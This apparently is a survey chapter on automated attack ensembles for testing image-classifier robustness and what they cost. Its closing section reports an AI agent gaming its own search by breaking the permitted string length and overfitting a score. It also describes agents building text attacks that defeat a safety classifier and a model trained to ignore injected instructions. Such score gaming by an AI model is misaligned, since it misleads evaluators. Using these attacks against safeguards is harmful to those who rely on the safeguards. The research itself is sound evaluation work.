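An evaluator can search for the best mix of existing attacks instead of designing a stronger one. The evaluator starts with a pool of candidate attacks and a cap on the total number of steps per image, then chooses which attacks to run and how many steps to give each. In the methods below, the developers choose this schedule in advance by trying the candidates on one or more models, then use it unchanged on new models.

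AutoAE, the method from *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, treats an ensemble $A$ as a list of pairs, each consisting of an attack $a$ and a number of steps $t$. Let $Q(A)$ be the share of images that the ensemble breaks. AutoAE starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the pair with the largest gain per step,

$$\frac{Q(A \oplus (a,t)) - Q(A)}{t},$$

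where $\oplus$ means adding the pair to the list. If two pairs tie, it takes the one with fewer steps. It stops when the best pair would add nothing or would push the total over the cap. At the end, it drops any run for which the list also contains a longer run of the same attack.

AutoAE can run every candidate once on a set of construction images, store which images each one breaks, and calculate all the gains from the stored results without running the ensembles.

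### Why the greedy rule comes close to the best ensemble

The guarantees for AutoAE depend on $Q$ being monotone and submodular. Adding an attack to an ensemble therefore never lowers $Q$, and never raises it by more than adding the same attack to a subset of that ensemble would.

$Q$ is submodular because, on a single image, a new attack improves an ensemble only if it breaks the image and every attack already in the ensemble fails. Every attack in any smaller ensemble contained in it then fails too, so the new attack improves the smaller ensemble by the same amount. Averaging over images preserves this property. The argument assumes that a given attack always breaks the same images, so AutoAE fixes the random seeds.

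If AutoAE's ensemble uses $T$ steps in total, it breaks at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible ensemble of $T$ steps. For the proof, let $Q^*$ be the best ensemble's success rate and $\Delta_j$ the gap between $Q^*$ and AutoAE's success rate before its $j$-th pick. Adding the whole of the best ensemble at that point would close the gap in $T$ steps, a gain of at least $\Delta_j/T$ per step. By submodularity, at least one of its attacks gains that much per step when added alone. AutoAE takes the pair with the highest gain per step, so a pick of $t_j$ steps closes at least a fraction $t_j/T$ of the gap:

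$$\Delta_{j+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\right)\Delta_j.$$

Because $1 - x \le e^{-x}$ and the $t_j$ add up to $T$, the gap that remains at the end is at most $Q^*/e$.

The second guarantee is that, without a cap, the average number of steps before an image breaks is at most four times the lowest average any schedule could achieve. Streeter and Golovin (2008) proved this bound in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* while working on how to divide computing time among programs that solve logic problems.

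They plot the share of images still unbroken against the number of steps spent. The area under this curve is the average number of steps. Let $R_j$ be the unbroken share before the greedy rule's $j$-th pick, and $s_j$ the share that pick breaks per step. No schedule can break these remaining images faster than $s_j$ per step, so after $R_j/(2s_j)$ steps even the best schedule leaves a share of at least $R_j/2$ unbroken. A rectangle of that width and height therefore fits under the best schedule's curve. Together, the rectangles cover an area at least a quarter as large as the area under the greedy curve, which gives the factor of four.

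For a robust model, the factor of four applies only to images that the pool can break, since the average over all images is infinite if some never break. Nearly all the compute goes to the images that never break, so the factor is a weak guide to how much compute an evaluation needs.

Streeter and Golovin also show that guaranteeing a better ratio than either of these is NP-hard for problems of this general kind, but the difficulty doesn't matter much for a small pool. AutoAE's $\ell_\infty$ pool has five attacks with eight allowed step counts each. Each attack can also be left out, so there are $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible ensembles, and a computer could score all of them from the stored results and pick the best.

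### When the next attack does not fit

The 63% guarantee compares AutoAE with the best ensemble for the steps it actually used, which may be far fewer than the cap allows. Suppose an evaluator has ten inputs, a cap of 120 steps and three attacks:

- X takes 20 steps and breaks inputs 1 to 4.
- Y takes 50 steps and breaks inputs 1 to 6.
- Z takes 100 steps and breaks inputs 5 to 8.

The table shows how many new inputs each attack would break per step at each stage.

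| Stage | X | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pick | 4/20 = 0.20 | 6/50 = 0.12 | 4/100 = 0.04 | X |
| Second pick | 0 | 2/50 = 0.04 | 4/100 = 0.04 | Y, on the tie-break |
| Third pick | 0 | 0 | 2/100 = 0.02 | Z does not fit |

AutoAE stops after 70 steps, having broken six inputs, because adding Z would bring the total to 170. X and Z together would have used exactly 120 steps and broken eight inputs.

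This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because no combination of these attacks breaks more than six inputs in 70 steps. The same proof also gives a weaker bound. If AutoAE uses $u$ of the $B$ steps allowed, it achieves at least $1 - e^{-u/B}$ of the best result possible in $B$ steps. Here the bound is 44%, and AutoAE achieves 75%.

The result can be much worse. Suppose there are 100 inputs, one attack that breaks a single input in one step, and another that breaks all 100 in 120 steps. The first has the higher gain per step (1 input against 0.83), so AutoAE picks it. The second then no longer fits in the budget, so AutoAE stops with one input broken out of 100.

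Mathematicians have studied several repairs to the greedy rule. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) derive exact guarantees for two of them in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*. Keeping the better of the greedy result and the best single attack guarantees at least 35.8% of the best result possible within the cap. The guarantee rises to 42.9% if the greedy rule also skips attacks that don't fit and goes on to others that do, which in code means replacing one "break" with a "continue".

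Both repairs would fix the example with 100 inputs but not the one with X, Y and Z. After X and Y, nothing useful fits in the remaining 50 steps, and the best single attack also breaks six inputs. A third method, Greedy+Max, fixes it. At each stage, it also tries adding the attack that fits and would break the most new inputs, however many steps it takes, and it keeps the best ensemble found. After X, that attack is Z, which brings the total to eight broken inputs. *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019) proves that this method always achieves at least half of the best result possible within the cap.

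The cap matters less when it is much larger than the longest run. If no attack takes more than a tenth of the cap, the plain greedy rule already guarantees 59%, according to a formula from Baliga and colleagues. AutoAE was far from meeting this condition, because one of its candidate attacks could use all 1,000 steps by itself.

### AutoAE on 45 defences

The AutoAE paper builds one ensemble for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and one for $\ell_2$, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained network per norm. It deliberately uses weaker networks, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to test whether the ensembles would still work on stronger ones.

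The $\ell_\infty$ ensemble consists of 32 steps of APGD with cross-entropy, 63 of FAB, 160 of APGD with the scale-free loss, and 378 of MultiTargeted, which aims at several wrong classes. These add up to 633 steps out of a cap of 1,000, which also counted three shorter runs that AutoAE later dropped as redundant. If the step counts cover all target classes, the ensemble takes about 1,330 passes per surviving image, with three passes per FAB step and two per step of the other attacks. This is roughly a seventh of AutoAttack's maximum.

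Robust accuracy under AutoAE was lower than under AutoAttack on 34 of the 45 defences and the same on the other 11. On 29 defences, it was also below the lowest figure previously known from any attack. Most of the differences were tiny. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested under $\ell_\infty$, the median gap was about 0.05 points, and only three gaps exceeded 0.1. More usefully, AutoAE matched AutoAttack with far less compute.

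Two results look suspicious. One $\ell_2$ model's robust accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, although no other $\ell_2$ model moved by more than 0.10 points. In the other result, an ensemble built specifically for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model reduced that model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for the general ensemble. A measurement error seems more likely than the AutoAE paper's interpretation, which is that stronger construction models lead to stronger ensembles. The special ensemble has 664 steps, about as many as the general one, and three of its four attacks are the same or closely related. Yet it would have had to break about 2,000 test images that the general one missed.

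The guarantees cover only the network and images used for construction, so they don't apply to these results. (One of the 45 defences is the $\ell_2$ construction network, and there AutoAE and AutoAttack tie.) How well a schedule carries over to another network has to be tested, and the evidence is limited to deterministic models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The pool has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, so AutoAE offers little protection against gradient masking. The paper also doesn't compare the greedy rule with a simpler division of the same 1,000 steps, such as equal shares, so the good results may come more from the attacks in the pool than from the way AutoAE combined them.

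An evaluator could instead learn the schedule on the model under test. Streeter and Golovin describe an online version of the greedy rule that improves its schedule as jobs arrive, and each test image could be a job. Its average shortfall from 63% of the best fixed schedule's performance shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(T/n)\ln m}$, where $n$ is the number of jobs, $T$ the length of the schedule and $m$ the number of options. With 10,000 images, 20 blocks of 50 steps and 40 options, this is about nine percentage points, multiplied by an unknown constant. That is too loose to be a useful guarantee for a single test set, although the method might do better in practice.

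### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

All of these methods need a good pool of attacks, but published comparisons don't reliably show which attacks to include because they use different models, code and numbers of passes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 passes per image. Its software wraps the model to count passes, stops an attack that reaches the limit, and keeps the smallest successful change found by then. For attacks designed for a fixed $\epsilon$, the software searches for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which they succeed.

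They then score each attack on the whole curve of robust accuracy against distance. The benchmark is the attack frontier, the curve an evaluator gets by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the distance at which the frontier reaches zero, $S_a$ the area under attack $a$'s curve up to $\epsilon_0$, and $S_*$ the area under the frontier. With $\rho(0)$ for the accuracy without an attack, the optimality score is

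$$O_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - S_*}.$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. An attack therefore scores 0 if it breaks nothing within $\epsilon_0$ and 1 if it matches the frontier on every image. For example, if a model has 90% accuracy without an attack and $\epsilon_0 = 2$, the product is 1.8. If the frontier's area is 0.8, an attack with an area of 0.9 scores $(1.8 - 0.9)/(1.8 - 0.8) = 90\%$.

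Cinà and colleagues average the score over several models. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores were 97.6% under $\ell_\infty$, from targeted APGD, and 92.9% under $\ell_2$, where APGD tied with the DDN attack. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which they see as a reason to combine attacks. However, the comparison favours the frontier, which draws on all 33 implementations they ran under $\ell_\infty$, or up to 66,000 passes per image, while each attack has only 2,000.

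How an attack divides its passes can matter more than the choice of attack. Under $\ell_1$, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the version in another library. That version uses five random starting points by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying small values of $\epsilon$.

A high score shows only that an attack does well compared with the rest of the pool. If every attack in the pool fails on a defence that masks its gradients, the frontier is wrong, and a weak attack can score close to 100%.

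### Ensembles for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues object to giving each attack the same budget, because some attacks improve very little after their first 100 or 200 queries. They use a greedy rule like AutoAE's to divide one total budget among attacks, but replace the success rate at a single $\epsilon$ with the optimality score.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks. One is their own version of APGD, which shrinks the perturbation limit after a success and widens it after a failure during a run. Most attacks can run from the original image, from five random starting points, and towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A run can have up to 1,000 queries, in multiples of 100. Under $\ell_\infty$ that makes about 60 possible runs with ten lengths each, which gives far too many combinations to try them all.

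If run $a$ has $q_a$ queries and the evaluator considers extending it to $\hat q$, the gain per query is

$$g = \frac{\bar{O}(\text{after}) - \bar{O}(\text{before})}{\hat q - q_a},$$

where $\bar O$ is the ensemble's optimality score averaged over 17 training models. Unlike AutoAE, this rule charges only for the extra queries when it lengthens a run. It also considers only extensions that fit in the remaining budget, so it doesn't stop just because the most attractive one is too long.

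AutoAE's proof doesn't carry over directly, because the pool has extra rules about how queries can be assigned. A restart can get queries only once the attack's main run has some, and a run towards the third most likely class can't have more queries than the run towards the second. The extension with the best gain may therefore be unavailable when the greedy rule would select it. Scionis and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic.

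The rule only adds queries, so each of the ensembles recorded at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries contains the one before it. An evaluator can start with the smallest and extend the same run later. The table shows how the $\ell_\infty$ ensembles divide their queries, including restarts and targeted runs.

| Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minimum-norm APGD, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
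| Minimum-norm APGD, scale-free loss | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

Restarts take up 8,700 of the 12,000 queries, and targeted runs only 100. AutoAttack relies much more heavily on targeted runs.

### Mixed results on held-out models

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 models not used to build them. On the whole-curve score, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under $\ell_1$, on 12 under $\ell_2$ and on 10 under $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_\infty$ comparison may not be reliable, because most of the scores differ by a few tenths of a point or less and AutoAttack's curve is approximated with straight lines between ten measured points.

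The next table compares robust accuracy at AutoAttack's $\epsilon$ instead. The middle columns count the held-out models on which each ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last two columns give the average change in robust accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means a stronger attack.

| Norm | AutoAttack's queries per image | 4,000-query ensemble | 12,000-query ensemble | 12,000 queries against AutoAttack | 12,000 queries against 4,000 |
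|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 219 to 3,682 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 372 to 7,006 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 192 to 6,691 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

This comparison favours AutoAttack, which is designed for a single $\epsilon$, while the ensembles have to do well along the whole curve. Even so, the $\ell_\infty$ result is weak. Four of the five successes are ties, and AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy on all five ImageNet models. Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average. The lack of targeted runs may be part of the reason, since Croce and Hein found that targeted runs usually break more images than restarts do.

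The $\ell_2$ result is strong but gives little evidence about models trained to resist $\ell_2$ changes, because the held-out set contains none. Twelve held-out models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and one against $\ell_0$ changes, which alter only a few pixels. Four of the 17 construction models were trained against $\ell_2$ changes. The 12,000-query ensemble tied with AutoAttack on three of these and did 0.1 points worse on the fourth, even though the greedy rule had used them to choose the schedule. AutoAttack may therefore leave little room for improvement on models trained for the norm under test, and more on models trained for another norm.

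Under $\ell_1$, a small fixed budget compares poorly with AutoAttack. AutoAttack never needed more than 3,682 queries per image on the held-out models, because their $\ell_1$ robustness is low. The 4,000-query ensemble therefore used more compute on every model, yet it was the weaker attack on 11 of the 13, where it found a higher robust accuracy. With 12,000 queries it did better on most of them, but used at least three times as much compute as AutoAttack. The extra queries also give the evaluator the rest of the curve.

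The schedules carry over well from the construction models to the held-out ones, with average optimality scores within 0.4 points of each other. However, the two groups are closely related, since nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same source as at least one construction model. Scionis and colleagues also acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't reliably evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

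An evaluator can't check how close the ensemble is to the frontier on a new model without running the entire pool on that model. The average score on earlier models gives a rough estimate if the new model resembles them.

### Rejecting a weaker defence early

Extra queries can only lower a measured curve, so an evaluation with fewer queries is sometimes enough to compare two defences. Suppose an evaluator has the full 12,000-query curve for defence A and wants to know whether a new defence B is better. Scionis and colleagues suggest first running the 4,000-query ensemble on B with the same images and norm. If B's curve is already below A's at every distance, the evaluator can reject B without running the remaining 8,000 queries. If the curves cross or lie close together, the evaluator resumes the run.

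The rule works in only one direction. If B's curve under a shorter attack lies above A's curve, a longer attack might still lower B's, so a defence that may be the new leader always needs testing with the full budget.

They illustrate the rule with the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model under $\ell_\infty$ and a much weaker one. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the weaker model's robust accuracy had fallen to 36.0% after 4,000 queries per image, while the top model's was still 66.7% after 12,000. Stopping the attack on the weaker model at 4,000 saves eight million queries over the 1,000 test images. With such a large gap, a few hundred queries per image might have been enough.

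The rule establishes that B can't beat A's current figure, but A's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might bring it below B's. If A masks its gradients and the ensemble misses this, an evaluator could reject a sound defence in favour of a broken one.

The rule rejects B only if B's curve is lower than A's at every distance, including distance zero, where the curve gives the accuracy without an attack. If B is slightly more accurate than A on unaltered images, the rule can never reject it, however easily attacks fool it. The evaluator can instead compare the areas under the two curves, which Scionis and colleagues suggest as a second check, or compare robust accuracy at one chosen $\epsilon$. Both figures can only fall as queries are added, so the same reasoning applies.

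At a fixed $\epsilon$, early rejection works with AutoAttack too. If the rival still classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, the evaluator can reject the candidate once it misclassifies 401. This will often happen early in the run, because the two APGD attacks, which run first, produce nearly all the successful adversarial examples on standard robust models.

The smallest ensemble, with 4,000 queries, is usually enough to rank the models that Scionis and colleagues tested. They ranked all 30 by the area under the curve, separately for each of four norms and two datasets. In six of the eight rankings, the order was identical with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. In the other two, only a few neighbouring models tied or swapped places. But the three ensembles use much the same attacks, so a defence that defeats all of those attacks but is vulnerable to others would be ranked too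 high at every budget.

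## What it costs to search for new attacks

If a defence defeats every attack in an ensemble, more queries won't help, and the evaluator has to find a different attack. If the search takes $S$ GPU hours and the new attack takes $R$ GPU hours per defence, testing $n$ defences takes $S + nR$ GPU hours. A speed-up that covers only $R$ doesn't include the search time.

Experts usually search for new attacks by hand, adapting a known attack to the weak points of one defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that hand-made attacks reuse many of the same parts, so they wrote a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that tries combinations of these parts on a given defence. Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack is unrelated and doesn't search for new attacks.

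### What the tool can change

The search tool of Yao and colleagues makes three kinds of choice:

- **The attack and its settings.** It has eight attacks, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack. The settings include the number of steps, the number of restarts and, for randomised networks, the number of draws to average.
- **The loss.** It has five formulas, most of which can use either the network's raw scores or its probabilities, with or without a target class.
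- **The network.** Some defences add a layer that spoils the gradient. The tool can remove such a layer if its input and output have the same size. It can also keep the layer in the forward pass and replace it with a simpler function in the backward pass.

The choice of replacement function can greatly affect the measured accuracy. One defence re-encodes the pixels in a way that has no useful gradient. A 50-step APGD attack left the defended network with 18.5% accuracy when the backward pass skipped the encoding, but 3.7% when it used a small trained network as the replacement.

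The tool uses the altered network only to create adversarial images. It then checks every image on the original network, so removing a layer can't produce false successes.

### How the search works

The tool first tries the possible changes to the network with a standard APGD attack and keeps the best version. It then searches for the attack that breaks the most images, removes those images, and searches again on the rest. It normally stops after three attacks. AutoAE builds its ensembles in a similar way but divides each gain by the number of steps, whereas this tool doesn't count an attack's running time as long as it stays within a limit.

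For each of the three attacks, the tool tries 64 candidates. A statistical model called a Tree of Parzen Estimators selects their settings by comparing the best candidates so far with the rest and favouring settings that resemble the best. Across nine defences, this lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points more than random settings did, and by 8 points more on one defence. But many GPUs can test random settings at once, because no trial depends on an earlier one.

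The time limit is 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, depending on the network's size. A candidate that exceeds the limit gets the worst possible score.

Testing all 64 candidates on thousands of images would take too long, so the tool uses successive halving. It scores every candidate on a few images, keeps the best quarter, and scores those again on twice as many images.

| Round | Candidates | Images | Attack runs |
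|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 11,200 |

Scoring all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600 runs, so halving saves 56%. Each round after the first tests a quarter as many candidates on twice as many images, so it takes half as many runs as the round before. The total therefore stays below 12,800 runs however many rounds there are.

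The published procedure also repeats some work, because each enlarged sample contains the previous one and the tool runs the remaining candidates on the whole sample. If it stored the earlier results, the three rounds would take 6,400 + 1,600 + 800 = 8,800 runs.

### What small samples get wrong

With 100 images, the measured success rate of a candidate that breaks half of all images has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the first round can't reliably separate two attacks that differ by one or two points. Halving tolerates some of this noise, since a good attack only has to finish in the top 16 to get a second test. The larger samples in later rounds also help expose candidates that did well by luck.

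Rare successes are harder to detect. If an attack can break 1% of the surviving points, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing none of them, and the attack then ties with one that breaks nothing. Such ties are common on robust models once the first attack has removed the easy images.

The tool breaks ties with the cross-entropy loss, which can show that one attack has brought the images closer to misclassification than another. The published formula subtracts this loss from the score. That would favour the weaker attack if the loss has its usual meaning, so the sign is probably a mistake. The loss is an imperfect guide because it can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. When no candidate succeeds on any image, the choice is close to random, and the tool sometimes ends its sequence with a very weak attack, which does no harm if no better candidate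 exists.

Yao and colleagues halved the search time by starting with 50 images instead of 100. Over eight defences, average robust accuracy was 10.12% with the shorter search and 9.96% with the full one, compared with 12.87% under AutoAttack. The shorter search kept about 95% of the full search's improvement over AutoAttack.

### Search times and results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared their tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences, using one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. AutoAttack took 109 hours in total. The attacks the tool found took 65 hours to run, but finding them took another 192. For every defence, the search and the resulting attack together took longer than AutoAttack.

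They also show that the search takes at most four-thirds of the time allowed for running the attacks. With the usual settings, the search makes at most $3 \times 12{,}800 = 38{,}400$ attack runs, while three attacks on 10,000 images make at most 30,000. When measured, the search took about three times as long as the final run. This is consistent with the limit because the chosen attacks usually finish well within the time allowed, and later attacks skip images that earlier attacks have already broken.

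The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give minutes spent running the new attack and searching for it.

| Defence | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, new attack | AutoAttack, minutes | New attack, minutes | Search, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (adversarial training) | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| Xiao (k-winners) | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| Grathwohl with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% | 114 | 374 | 1,023 |
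| Stutz (rejects suspicious inputs) | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| The same, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |
| Xiao, adversarially trained | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
| The same, 30-second limit | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |

On ten of the 24 defences, the tool found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and the extra examples made up 3.0% to 50.8% of the test set (or of the accepted inputs, for defences that reject some). On the other 14, the robust accuracies measured by the tool and AutoAttack were within 0.7 percentage points of each other.

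Nearly all the benefit came on defences that do something other than adversarial training. The ten include networks that reject suspicious inputs, transform the input at random or mask their gradients. Yao and colleagues built three of the ten themselves by combining existing parts, such as adding random rotation to an existing classifier, so the count overstates how often the tool would help on other researchers' defences.

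On the five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the tool's robust accuracy was at most 0.08 points lower than AutoAttack's. That is less than the 0.42-point spread between three searches on one of these models, which gave 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%. AutoAttack gave 60.04% on the same model. An evaluator who searches for a new attack on such a model will probably gain little from the extra compute.

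The two rows for Xiao's adversarially trained model show how a time limit can make a search miss a successful attack. The successful attack, NES, estimates the gradient from many forward passes at nearby points, so it doesn't depend on the network's own gradient. It took about 14 seconds per image, but the tool had rejected any attack slower than one second. Raising the limit to 30 seconds cut robust accuracy from 63.56% to 17.70%, but the search took 26 hours and the final run took 38 hours.

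A precaution that takes less compute would be to try the slow attacks on a few surviving images before setting the time limit. At 14 seconds per image, NES takes about 23 minutes on 100 images, and it broke around 70% of the images that the faster attacks had missed. Even a poorly tuned version would probably have broken enough to show that one second was too short.

Stutz's defence shows a similar problem with the number of attacks. Extending the sequence from three attacks to eight lowered its accuracy by another 13 points and roughly doubled both the search time and the running time. If the third attack still breaks many images, the evaluator should keep searching.

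### Searching for attacks that also run quickly

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't consider running time when it compares candidates within the limit. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) include running time in their search in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*. They build a chain of attacks, each starting from the image the previous one altered. After each attack, they bring the image back within the perturbation limit if necessary.

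The search minimises

$$-\sum_x \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the chain breaks } x\right] + \alpha \sum_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of steps in the $i$-th attack and $\alpha$ sets the price of a step. The published value for the $\ell_\infty$ search is 0.001, so 1,000 extra steps count as much as one broken image out of the 4,000 used in the search. Such a low price has little influence. The caps on chain length and on steps per attack probably did more to keep the chain short.

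To find the chain, Mao and colleagues used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm designed for problems with more than one objective. It starts with 20 random chains and produces ten new ones in each of 40 generations by combining and altering the best so far, so it tests about 420 chains. They compared it with three other search methods on one adversarially trained model:

| Search method | Search time | Robust accuracy |
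|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 chains | 8 hours | 52.09% |
| Reinforcement learning | 120 GPU hours | 51.44% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 120 GPU hours | 50.02% |
| NSGA-II | 72 GPU hours | 49.18% |

NSGA-II beat both slower methods. The comparison with random search is less fair, because random search ran for only a ninth of the time. At the same speed, it could have tried 900 chains in 72 hours.

The chain Mao and colleagues found has three attacks. The first two take 50 and 25 steps towards each of nine target classes, and the last takes 125 untargeted steps, for a total of 800 steps. They compare this with 4,850 for AutoAttack and claim a sixfold speed-up. The AutoAttack figure doesn't match the standard version, which computes at most 1,900 gradients per image. By that measure, the speed-up is 2.4. Counting forward and backward passes together gives a factor of six, with about 1,600 passes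 for the chain and 9,700 for AutoAttack.

Mao and colleagues used the same chain on six other CIFAR-10 defences, then ran a separate search for each. These searches lowered robust accuracy by another 0.11 points on average. At 72 GPU hours each, the six searches would have taken 432 GPU hours.

### When a search pays for itself

A search pays for itself once the time saved on later evaluations exceeds the time spent searching. If the old evaluation takes $A$ hours per defence and the new one takes $R$, this happens when

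$$n > \frac{S}{A - R}.$$

AutoAE needed around half as many GPU hours as Composite Adversarial Attacks to build its ensembles, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. That would be about 36 hours, given Mao and colleagues' 72. A rough count of passes suggests somewhat fewer. AutoAE's five $\ell_\infty$ attacks, each run at eight different lengths on 5,000 images, need about 125 million passes if none stops early. That is nearly twice what AutoAttack needs for the wide ResNet in Melis and colleagues' ablation.

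Here $A$ is 11.2 hours, the median time AutoAttack needed on Yao and colleagues' five RobustBench models. The table's estimates of $R$ come from the number of passes per surviving image. The table also compares each search with running only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, which takes about 2.3 hours and requires no search.

| Search | Search time | Time per defence | Defences needed to beat AutoAttack | Defences needed to beat two APGD attacks |
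|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Adversarial Attacks | 72 hours | 1.8 hours | 8 | more than 150 |
| AutoAE | 36 hours | 1.5 hours | 4 | nearly 50 |

These are rough estimates, since the searches and evaluations ran on different hardware. AutoAE's $\ell_\infty$ ensemble was used unchanged on 30 defences, so it easily passed the first threshold. Spread over those 30, the search took about 1.2 GPU hours per defence. But most of the apparent saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, and an evaluator can leave them out without running a search.

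Searching on a small network and then testing large ones makes up for the search time much sooner. Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes 114.6 hours on the top CIFAR-10 model. AutoAE's ensemble would save nearly 100 of those hours, enough to make up for the search time on that model alone. Even compared with the two APGD attacks, the ensemble would save enough time after five such models.

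All of this assumes that the attack works about as well on later defences as on the model used for the search. The evidence supports this for adversarially trained networks. AutoAE's ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 45 defences, and Mao and colleagues gained little by searching again. However, they warn that an attack may not transfer to a different kind of defence.

Yao and colleagues found attacks that worked best against particular defences but wouldn't be sensible defaults for other models. Against one defence that rejects inputs, the best was Square Attack with an unusual loss. Against another, it was a fairly weak form of PGD, because stronger attacks made the network so confident that the defence detected them.

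A new search is worthwhile when a defence adds a new mechanism, such as a detector, a random transformation or a layer without a useful gradient. If the defence only changes how the network is trained, reusing an existing attack should usually be enough. When it is unclear whether a new search is needed, a half-size search takes half the time and would reveal most large failures.

### Searches by language-model agents

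A search tool can only combine the parts its developers gave it, and someone has to get the defence's code running first. Language-model agents can do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images for each. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy by more than half.

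The agents cost from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. They also needed 24 to 56 hours on one GPU with 16 GB of memory, apparently for the whole benchmark, which would be 19 to 45 minutes per defence.

Of the 75 defences, 24 came from a self-study course and had clean, simple code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these (75%) but only six of the 51 defences with real research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on those 51, breaking 11 (21%).

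The more expensive model succeeded less often. If the average prices also hold for the 51 real defences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $26 for six successes, or $4 each, and the o1 agent cost about $191 for three, or $64 each.

Most failures came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a working forward pass for 31 of the 51 real defences and useful gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The models tested came out in 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so today's agents would probably succeed much more often.

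*Claudini* (2026) uses newer agents to write reusable attack algorithms rather than to attack each input directly. The algorithms target language models, using gradients to find a short string of text that forces the model to give a chosen answer. An agent reads the code and results of more than 30 existing attacks, writes a new one, tests it within a fixed compute budget and repeats the process.

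One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. After 100 experiments, the best new attack succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing attack. A second, independent search reached 75%.

The attack runs during this search used little compute. Each experiment had a budget of $10^{15}$ floating-point operations, so 100 of them used at most $10^{17}$. The final test allowed $3 \times 10^{17}$ for a single attack, three times the limit for the whole search. The search total excludes the compute the agent used to read results and write code.

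In the other search, the agent looked for attacks that would work on many models. It developed them on three small language models, using random text as the target, without seeing the defence they would later be tested against. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The best existing attack succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning. Beating this defence therefore didn't require a new search, although the attacks and the new task still had a lot in common.

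The agent also needed far fewer experiments than ordinary tuning. Optuna, a program that proposes settings based on earlier trials, ran 100 trials for each of 25 existing attacks, or 2,500 trials. By its sixth experiment, the agent had an attack with a lower loss than Optuna reached in any of them. But the agent depended heavily on earlier work. When it started from a single known attack instead of the full collection, it ended with a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12, despite having internet access.

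Agents can also waste a search by improving the score without improving the attack. In the first search against the safeguard model, the agent ran out of useful ideas after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the attack string beyond the permitted limit, tried many random seeds and started each run from the previous best answer. The loss on the training request fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on new requests. Evaluators therefore need to keep some inputs hidden from the agent and count the compute used to test on them as part of the search.

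## Costs at ImageNet scale

Most of the compute figures so far come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually take them at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the network 49 times as many input values.

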